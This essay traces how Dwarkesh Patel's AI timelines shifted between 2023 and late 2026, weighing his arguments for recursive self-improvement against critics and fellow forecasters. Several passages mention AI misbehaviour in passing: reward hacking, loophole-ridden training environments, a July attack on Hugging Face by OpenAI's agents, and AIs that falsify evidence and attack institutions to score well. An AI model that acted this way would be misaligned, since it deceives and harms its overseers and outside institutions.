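Patel kept his view that current models learn poorly. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a conversation with Max Farrens on 24 November, he answers a reader called Jim, who uses AI every day at work and sees nothing like an explosion. Patel replies that he spent a year and a half arguing that poor learning makes models less productive. He says AIs are still worse than people at almost everything. He puts information technology at roughly 1% of the economy, and well-scoped coding at a small part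 of that. He calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that still "can't be my video editor".

His forecast only requires the next model to be a very good AI researcher, even if it can't work as an editor. He imagines that such a system, perhaps GPT-7 or GPT-8, would produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. GPT-6 is narrow too, but it does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did. After another improvement of that size, he expects models to be general in the way that people are.

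This is the weakest step in the argument. The progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 did not solve the editing problem, so an equal amount might produce a model that is far better at everything else but still can't learn an editor's job. Patel needs the automated researchers to find something that human researchers haven't found in those six years. They may well find it, because they would try many more ideas, but then the forecast depends on the search succeeding, not on the amount of progress.

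Testing is also slow, because Patel's original standard was whether an AI editor understood the job as well as a person after six months. If scoring each new method took six months, researchers could make at most two rounds of improvements in the year he allows. They would need a test that takes hours and predicts the six-month result.

### Who defines the metric

Cindy Wu, who replied to the essay on X, thinks finding such tests is most of the work of making AGI. Somebody has to define a score before it can be improved, and a badly defined score can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what its designers wanted. She says that turning vague goals into measures that models can't game takes data and environments, and that Patel avoids the problem by saying AI will automate the data.

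Patel first argues that AI research already has good measures. In pretraining, the measure is the loss on text the model hasn't seen, which is exactly what researchers are trying to reduce. For general ability, he suggests testing how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

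The loss is the best of these, because anyone can compute it and it is hard to cheat on text that is really new. But it brings back the Skeptic's 2023 question of whether a lower loss makes a model able to do a job. Passing the relativity test would be very impressive, but if a model always fails, researchers can't tell which change helped. The test may also be unfair, since Einstein relied on nineteenth-century physics that no text from before 1700 contains.

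Learning unfamiliar video games comes closest to the ability that Patel says is missing, and ARC-AGI-3 already tests something like this. GPT-6 Astra does well on it, especially with OpenAI's own software, yet Patel still can't use GPT-6 as an editor. Either learning a small game is much easier than learning a job, or the high scores depend heavily on the software around the model, and both explanations support Wu.

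The second part of his answer is that improvements in learning methods carry over to other tasks. Researchers designed the transformer to beat earlier translation systems, and it also proved good at predicting ordinary text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on high-school mathematics and simple coding, and people now use them for many other things. A flaw in one measure therefore matters less, because a real improvement should appear on many measures.

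This fits with the doubt he expressed in June that practice on checkable tasks would carry over to politics or business. A model trained to do mathematics may gain little skill at negotiation, though the same training method could teach negotiation to another model, given suitable data. The method would still need examples or feedback from each field, unless it also enabled models to learn from much less.

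Patel says the data won't be a bottleneck either, because automated researchers could do the filtering and synthetic writing that improved the public datasets in his study with Han. This is a fair reply for pretraining but a weaker one for RL environments, since the computer tasks that a language model proposed for OSWorld 2.0 were full of loopholes. Wu describes this failure, which better models may fix.

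### Diminishing returns

Other critics accept that AIs will do useful research but question whether the gains will build on themselves. Smith summarises their arguments, including those the technologist Ramez Naam made in September. Naam argued that OpenAI's agents could automate only short pieces of research, that each increase in ability should add less speed than the one before, and that faster progress would need exponentially more computing power and money. He also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. In a second article he argued that large groups of agents are less effective than many people believe. Theo Jaffee made a similar point about OpenAI's figures.

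METR's report weakens Naam's last point, because unreleased models show an acceleration that is barely visible in the public ones. OpenAI's November update weakens his first point, although agents working without help still failed on 65% of tasks lasting four to eight hours. His argument about returns doesn't depend on either set of figures.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of it was costing more in research spending. From a model of recursive self-improvement, they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. A simple version of this kind of model shows when that would prevent an explosion. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms and *R* the amount of research effort:

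growth rate of A = k × R ÷ A^β

Here *k* is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. While people do the research, *R* grows slowly, because a lab can hire only so many researchers. If AIs do the research on a fixed number of chips, algorithms that are twice as efficient let the lab run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(1−β). If β is 0.5, algorithms that are four times as efficient double the growth rate, and progress explodes. If β is 1.5, the same improvement halves the growth rate, and progress fades.

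So an explosion can happen even if ideas get harder to find, as long as β stays below 1. The condition is stricter if research depends on experiments as well as thinking. With equal weight on both and fixed computing power for experiments, *R* grows only as the square root of *A*, and an explosion needs β below 0.5. Better algorithms reduce the computing power some experiments need, so the true limit is probably between 0.5 and 1. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration in a July note for METR. Smith thinks only time will show whether AI gets better at finding ideas faster than ideas get harder to find.

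METR looked inside Anthropic for limits on further progress and saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would block it in the next 12 months. This is some of the best evidence for Patel, since few outsiders could have looked. But METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more data, and says it isn't confident. Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

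Even without a bottleneck, Patel's year of progress would be very hard to achieve. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so the progress to GPT-6 took about six years. Repeating it in one year would require six times the average speed, or three times what METR measured. Much of the earlier progress also came from bigger training runs. At the fourfold annual growth that Patel has cited, training computation rises about 4,000-fold in six years, and automated researchers can't build data centres that quickly. If computation grew fourfold during the explosion, better algorithms would have to make up the remaining factor of 1,000 as well as match six years of improvements in algorithms and data. If progress needs that much new hardware, superintelligence by 2030 becomes much less likely, however good the AI researchers are.

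### Whether an explosion matters, and who updated late

Smith doubts that the debate is very useful. He notes that AI took three years to go from failing at addition to solving problems too hard for any human mathematician, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. Even at the current steady rate, he expects AI to be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. If an explosion is possible, he thinks slowing AI down by half would only delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037.

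He also questions whether a sudden jump in ability would produce a sudden jump in the economy. A technology usually becomes worth adopting in one use at a time, and productivity in each use rises quickly and then levels off, as happened with electric power. This argument is compatible with Patel's forecast, which is about what AIs will be able to do, but it counts against Patel's older claim that companies would quickly spend trillions on an AI that could do most jobs.

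The explosion does matter for Patel's date, though. He earlier read the evidence as putting superintelligence most of a decade away at a steady pace, and only the expected acceleration brings it about by 2030. The explosion also matters to people who have to prepare, because a few years of steady improvement give them time to react to each new model, while the same progress compressed into one year might not.

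Zvi Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint in his newsletter, that the forecasters who changed their minds in November should have done so earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing this acceleration for months, and he asks why anybody needed METR staff inside a company to believe them. He doesn't think everyone should now expect superintelligence in 2027, and warns that some people are going too far by treating it as the normal case.

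His criticism only partly applies to Patel. Patel published a week after METR did, but he says he had been changing his mind for three months, and Anthropic's index and OpenAI's spending figures were public by September. But company claims deserve less weight than an outside check when the companies are raising money and rating their own work. Several well-informed people were also surprised. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and Kokotajlo had given benchmark trends about a 4% chance of accelerating as they did.

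## His forecasts over time and the questions he asked guests

Three weeks before METR published its report on Anthropic, Patel told the economist Tyler Cowen he thought the world was "a couple years away" from AI systems that match humans "across all cognitive domains", think much faster and vastly outnumber them. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes the interview on 15 October. So METR's report probably strengthened a view he already held, although he puts the report first in his November essay.

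Someone at Anthropic had also told him privately, about two days before the interview, to expect AIs to beat people at AI research within nine months, which would be about July 2027. Patel asked whether the reason was a new model or a test result, and the person replied, "I can't talk about it." In Patel's 2023 essay, the Believer had relied on lab researchers who were confident for reasons they couldn't share, and the Skeptic had refused to count that as evidence.

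### The forecasts

The early 2026 entry is Patel's recollection from that November, and the October entry comes from the Cowen interview. The others come from his essays.

| When | What Patel was forecasting | Odds or wording |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | AGI, meaning AI that can automate most cognitive labour | 70% by 2040 |
| June 2025 | AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish | Even odds by 2028 |
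| June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | Even odds by 2032 |
| December 2025 | AGI, meaning AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs | "in the next decade or two" |
| December 2025 | AI learns on the job at a human level | "may take another 5 to 10 years" |
| Early 2026 | Superintelligence | "at least the better part of a decade" |
| October 2026 | AI matches people in every cognitive field | "a couple years away" |
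| November 2026 | AI is as good as the best human AI researchers | A couple of years, "possibly only a couple of months" |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, "plausibly as early as next year" |

Patel's forecasts move from 2040 to 2032, then to between 2035 and 2045, then to 2030. Much of this movement comes from changes in what he was forecasting. Automating most cognitive labour is easier than completely automating 95% of jobs, because an AI could do most of the work in every office and still leave each job with something only a person can do. He also made forecasts about a single task (filing taxes), a single ability (learning a job) and superintelligence, which is harder than anything else in the table.

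The table gives two forecasts only for learning on the job and superintelligence. Patel's forecast for learning on the job hardly changed during 2025, going from even odds by 2032 to a range of roughly 2031 to 2036. His forecast for superintelligence moved within one year from about the mid-2030s to 2030 or earlier, the only clear change of mind in the table. The new forecast also reversed his December 2025 prediction that the labs wouldn't have automated all knowledge work by 2030.

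The evidence for one side of that change is a recollection, but it fits a question Patel asked in September. He opened his debate with Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill by asking why, leaving aside wars and bans, the world might reach 2036 without "billions of crazy superintelligences". By asking for the likeliest obstacle, he treated their arrival within ten years as the normal case.

Patel's 2023 forecast gave a 70% chance of AGI by the end of 2040, while his later forecast gave even odds of AI learning on the job by 2032. The dates therefore differ in both the probability and the event they refer to. If the yearly chance of AGI stayed constant from the end of 2023, the earlier forecast would imply a chance of about 6.8% a year and even odds by late 2033, close to the 2032 date.

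Patel seems to have grown a little less confident in between. The Limitless Podcast's summary of an interview about the scaling era, probably from 2025, gives his chance of AGI by 2040 as 60%. The summary may have rounded what he said, but the direction fits his June essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, where he wrote that trying to make models useful had "extended my timelines". If AGI and on-the-job learning arrive together, 50% by 2032 and 60% by 2040 leave only ten points for those eight years. That means a chance of less than 3% a year if AGI hasn't arrived by 2032, compared with nearly 9% a year before then. This resembles the sharp drop he expected once training computation stopped growing so fast.

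### Beside other forecasters

In 2023 Patel was more optimistic than some people in the field. Two weeks after *Will scaling work?* came out, Irpan (2024), an AI researcher, gave AGI a 10% chance by 2028, 25% by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2070. A straight line between the middle two figures gives about 38% by 2040, compared with Patel's 70%, though the two may not have meant quite the same thing by AGI.

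By June 2025 Patel's forecast was later than that of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, gave AI an even chance of learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's date for the same odds. Both men had recently moved their dates later. In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Kokotajlo said that his median for the intelligence explosion was a year later than it had been when he was writing the scenario. He and his colleagues had improved their forecasting model, and AI agents were slightly worse than he had expected.

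Patel's December 2025 essay therefore came at the end of a year in which many forecasters had become more cautious. Around then, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours recorded an episode, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, on why so many experts had longer timelines than a year before. Its sources include Patel's essay and his interview with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, "AGI is still 30 years away". Patel's scepticism was thus part of the evidence others cited for the shift, so it would be a mistake to count it again as independent support for their scepticism.

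The mood changed before Wiblin's video was out, and Patel was slow to follow. In early 2026 many experts were predicting an imminent explosion, while Patel still expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, which would mean around the mid-2030s. In late July 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, was that the first general AI system would be built, tested and publicly announced in October 2032. Such a system could exist for years before it automated 95% of office jobs, so Patel's dates were roughly compatible with the site's.

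The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI far later than both. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median "superforecaster", a forecaster with an outstanding record, in 2047. The institute's standard is demanding, since the AI must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Patel's standard for superintelligence is higher still, yet even before he changed his mind he expected superintelligence about fifteen years sooner than the panel expected AGI. The institute thought recent benchmark scores suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

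The AI Futures Project also brought its forecast forward in November. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, had expected a superhuman AI researcher around 2030, but Mowshowitz quotes him moving the date to 2027 after METR's report. Lifland and his colleagues also gave a 35 to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Patel allows until 2030 for an AI that beats experts at everything, so his date is later than theirs, though his "next year" overlaps with their forecast. Erdil, by contrast, gave such an AI about a 20% chance before 2029.

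On the whole, Patel followed other forecasters. Kokotajlo told him in 2025 that automated research would come first and then solve the learning problem, and Patel adopted that view about seventeen months later. He was ahead of people who waited for METR, but not of the AI Futures Project.

Patel did not reach his new view independently of the AI Futures Project. He thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of the November essay. Romeo Dean, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, had written an essay with Patel in October 2025 on spending on chips and data centres, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast archive. When Patel and the AI Futures Project agree that automated research will bring superintelligence quickly, their agreement is therefore closer to one opinion than to two independent ones.

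### Amodei in 2023 and the missing discoveries

Patel's first question to Dario Amodei in 2023 was why scaling works at all. *The Scaling Era* includes that question and begins its discussion of scaling with Amodei's reply that nobody knows.

He also asked why Amodei thought data wouldn't limit progress. Amodei replied that there were many sources of data and many ways to generate more, and that he shouldn't go into details. Patel included the exchange a few months later in *Will scaling work?*, as part of the Believer's case. The Skeptic in that essay objects that the available data falls short by a factor of 100,000, which is roughly the objection Amodei had declined to answer in detail.

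Another question lasted longer. Patel asked Amodei why models that know so much about so many fields don't connect ideas from them and discover something new. A person who had memorised that much medicine and chemistry, for example, might be expected to notice a link that specialists had missed. When Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and the writer Scott Alexander about *AI 2027*, a ten-minute chapter had the title "Why LLMs aren't making discoveries". He came back to it in November 2026, writing that AIs are now doing exactly this kind of "search-and-match discovery" in mathematics. (He says he asked the question "only two years ago", but the interview was in 2023, so the change took over three years.)

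The results in mathematics answer his question only for a field where a computer can check each proposed connection. A suggested link between a drug and a disease takes much longer to verify, so the question is still open for most of science. Patel's case for automated AI research depends on that research being more like mathematics than medicine.

### How the thesis about learning became a standing question

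The May 2025 interview with Douglas and Bricken led directly to an essay. Patel asked them about his failed attempts to automate his podcast work, and Douglas blamed the lack of a feedback loop built for it. In the essay, Patel names both men and argues against their views. He gives 2028 as his date for AI doing taxes in response to their forecast of 2026.

That essay is also his most popular, with 1,454 likes in the archive listing, against 508 for the December 2025 essay, 359 for *Will scaling work?* and 339 for the interview with Karpathy. It would be natural to raise such a popular argument with guests, and he did so with several over the following nine months.

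Patel interviewed Richard Sutton in the autumn of 2025, and they debated whether a language model can be the starting point for an AI that learns from experience. Sutton thought it could not, and Patel disagreed in a reply he recorded afterwards.

In October he raised the lack of continual learning with Andrej Karpathy, adding that it was hard to tell how long a solution would take. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* reports that Karpathy cited his 15 years of experience with predictions and said that, averaging things out, "it feels like a decade to me". Mowshowitz wasn't sure whether Karpathy meant a decade for useful agents or for full AGI, and thought a decade was very slow for agents. Six weeks later Patel expected AGI "in the next decade or two" and human-level learning in another 5 to 10 years. He doesn't say that Karpathy influenced those dates, though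 he uses Karpathy's phrase "cognitive core" in the same essay.

Karpathy soon changed his view. 80,000 Hours contrasts his October remarks, in which he called AI agents slop, with what he wrote two months later after trying new coding agents. He said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and that somebody had handed out a "powerful alien tool". Patel published his cautious essay between the two statements and held to its view for about eight more months.

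Patel's interview with Ilya Sutskever, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, came out on 25 November 2025. One chapter is titled "What are we scaling?", and Sutskever's answer is the title of the episode. He added that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Patel also asked about models learning while in use, and Sutskever said that the model his company, Safe Superintelligence, is building will learn from deployment. On 2 December Patel published his essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, and the first chapter of the recorded version is also titled "What are we scaling?"

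He asked Amodei the same thing in February 2026. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, Patel said that reinforcement learning has "no publicly known scaling law" and that it isn't clear whether the training is supposed to teach skills or teach models how to learn. Amodei said that his hypothesis hadn't changed since 2017.

The first four chapters of that interview match the December essay closely:

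- "What exactly are we scaling?" repeats his complaint that people borrow pretraining's reputation to justify forecasts about RL.
- "Is diffusion cope?" takes its wording from his claim that slow adoption is an excuse.
- "Is continual learning necessary?" is his main thesis since June 2025, and lasts almost 17 minutes.
- "If AGI is imminent, why not buy more compute?" tests a lab's beliefs against its spending, as he had done with the Excel lessons.

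Together they take up the first 59 minutes. Patel had written down a set of arguments and then gave a lab's chief executive the chance to rebut them, which is useful to readers of the essay, who otherwise have only Patel's side. Mowshowitz was less patient and called Patel "remarkably obsessed with continual learning".

Amodei didn't think models' inability to learn on the job mattered much. Asked about Sutton's view, he called the comparison with people an interesting puzzle. He described learning in context as falling between a person's short-term and long-term learning. He was 90% confident that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years. His remaining doubt was mostly about tasks whose results are hard to verify.

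Patel replied that if models need verification, they aren't general. He then asked whether a lab could automate a software engineer without skills that carry over to work that can't be checked. Amodei said it could, although nobody can verify a whole company. Patel still held his own view in his June 2026 essays. By November he was arguing that AI research has enough checkable measures for narrow models to automate it, which is close to what Amodei had told him about software in February. He doesn't credit Amodei with the change, and nine months of results in mathematics explain it more simply than one interview answer.

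### The guests of autumn 2026

The September debate began with the case against Patel's later forecast. When asked about 2036, all three guests described how progress could continue without leading to superintelligence.

Millidge described a scenario in which AIs become extremely good at anything people put into a benchmark or a training environment, but a gap between training and the real world remains and continual learning is still unsolved. He thought this unlikely, because RL was already producing skills that generalize. Schulman described a cycle in which people greet each new model as AGI and find it dumb after a month or so, because its weakest abilities hold back the rest. He said a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make that person 100 times more productive. O'Neill's answer depended on how far the current recipe, a transformer trained with RL, is from the best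 learner that could run on a chip. If it is far, even a million copies of a slightly superhuman researcher might be improving the wrong thing.

Patel returned to Schulman's point on 24 November, when he replied to his critics. He granted that weak abilities hold current AIs back, but expected faster research to fix this. The three guests hadn't persuaded him that the obstacles would last, though he had spent the first 18 minutes of the debate on those obstacles two months before he published. He continued to ask guests for the other side in later episodes.

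Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was a guest within days of METR's report. Patel asked him why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. The question follows from the December essay's argument that an AI as capable as office workers would earn trillions. Patel also asked again about learning from experience, and Christiano's answer, according to the chapter title, was that superintelligence will be good at it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, and thought the danger of losing control had become severe even over the next 6 to 12 months. The developments that had most changed his views were AIs' performance in mathematics and computer science and the reports on Anthropic's speed. Patel cites the same two in his essay.

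By 27 November Patel was openly arguing one side. He told Erdil that he and Christiano had both explained why extreme superintelligence could come soon, and asked why Erdil thought it unlikely. Erdil replied that it depends on whether AIs can keep improving AI research for many orders of magnitude with a fixed pool of computing power and data. He didn't think the evidence justified much confidence that they can. Kokotajlo, answering the opposite question, said that full automation of research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that weaknesses like poor data efficiency would then "melt away relatively quickly".

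This was close to Kokotajlo's comment of June 2025, which Patel had come to agree with by then. Erdil had also changed his forecast. In his earlier episode with Besiroglu, he had put AGI about thirty years away, around 2055, and his median for full automation was now 2040. If he means much the same by AGI and full automation, Erdil, a leading doubter among the guests, had brought his date forward by about fifteen years.

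The new forecast also changed what Patel asked about. Mowshowitz noticed that the February interview with Amodei contained almost no discussion of alignment, the problem of making AIs pursue the goals their developers intend. Five of the eleven chapters in the Kokotajlo and Erdil episode concern whether to pause, how to deal with China, or how powerful AIs will treat people. Patel's expectation of superintelligence by 2030 is a good reason to ask such questions, and so is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which came between the two interviews. Patel told Cowen that he worried about AIs that falsify evidence and attack other institutions to score well.

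That month he was a guest on the podcast The Long Game, whose hosts asked him what it would take for the United States and China to agree on limits (*Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*, 2026). He had begun to ask others the same kind of question.

### What guests gave to the essays

Sholto Douglas has influenced Patel's writing over three years. Patel thanks him for comments on the 2023 dialogue, argues against his forecast in June 2025, and in November 2026 uses his unpublished idea that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Only one of these came from an interview. The November essay also grew out of private conversations, and Patel says he debated superintelligence "both on and off the podcast" while he was changing his mind.

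Patel's December 2025 essay draws on Millidge's blog post and his idea of agents pooling their lessons, and nine months later Millidge was a guest in a debate. One chapter of the debate covers how much progress data explains, a question Patel had raised in his June 2026 essay. Another covers why RL is working so well, after Patel had argued in November 2025 that it learns very little from each attempt.

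The idea of pooling lessons wasn't entirely new to him either. In January 2025, four months before the interview with Douglas and Bricken, he published *What fully automated firms will look like*. In its subtitle, he says that everyone is overlooking the advantages AIs have as a group, since people can copy, distil and merge them. Patel's earlier work can show that he already had an idea before he discussed it with a guest and used it in a later essay.

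He sometimes poses questions outside his interviews. In April 2025 he published an essay made up of them, *Questions about the Future of AI*, and a year later he offered a prize for blog posts on the big questions. These are easier to read as his own uncertainties than what he says to guests, because he isn't trying to draw an answer out of a particular person.

### Why the questions are weak evidence of his views

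Patel's hardest questions to guests don't always reflect his own forecasts. He argued against Sutton in the autumn of 2025, then used Sutton's position to challenge Amodei in February. In September he asked three researchers for the best case against recursive self-improvement, and shortly afterwards he argued in favour of it.

Chapter titles are also a rough guide, because they are written after the recording and show what was discussed but not who raised it. In September, for example, Millidge brought up continual learning in his first answer, although Patel's question hadn't mentioned it.

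In the notes to the September debate, Patel recommends Grok Bot, an AI agent whose maker sponsors the podcast. He says his team uses it to match his notes to moments in a rough cut, suggest edits from a file of his preferences, and send him the best clips. Choosing clips was one of the jobs that models did badly in June 2025. A paid endorsement isn't good evidence that they now do it well, and the process he describes still involves human editors. But the file of preferences is a small example of the stored notes that Mowshowitz had recommended and Patel had doubted.

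The list of interviews above also leaves out most of the podcast. In spring 2026, between the Amodei interview and the June essays, Patel released at least six episodes whose titles are unrelated to learning on the job. The 6 March episode was about how imitating ancient Rome led to the scientific revolution, according to the podcast's home page. In May he spent more than two hours with David Reich on the Bronze Age and human evolution. Some of the episodes about AI had a different focus too. He talked to Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, about chips and China, and to Reiner Pope about how companies train and serve language models. Pope runs MatX, the chip company Patel has invested in.

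In two of those spring episodes, Michael Nielsen discussed how science progresses and the mathematician Terence Tao discussed Kepler and Newton. Both subjects are close to the question about discoveries that Patel had asked Amodei in 2023, and Patel's November forecast begins from discoveries in mathematics, so the episodes may have been part of his preparation for it. They may equally reflect his interest in the history of science, which he has been interviewing people about since before he wrote about AI. He doesn't mention either episode when he explains what changed his mind.
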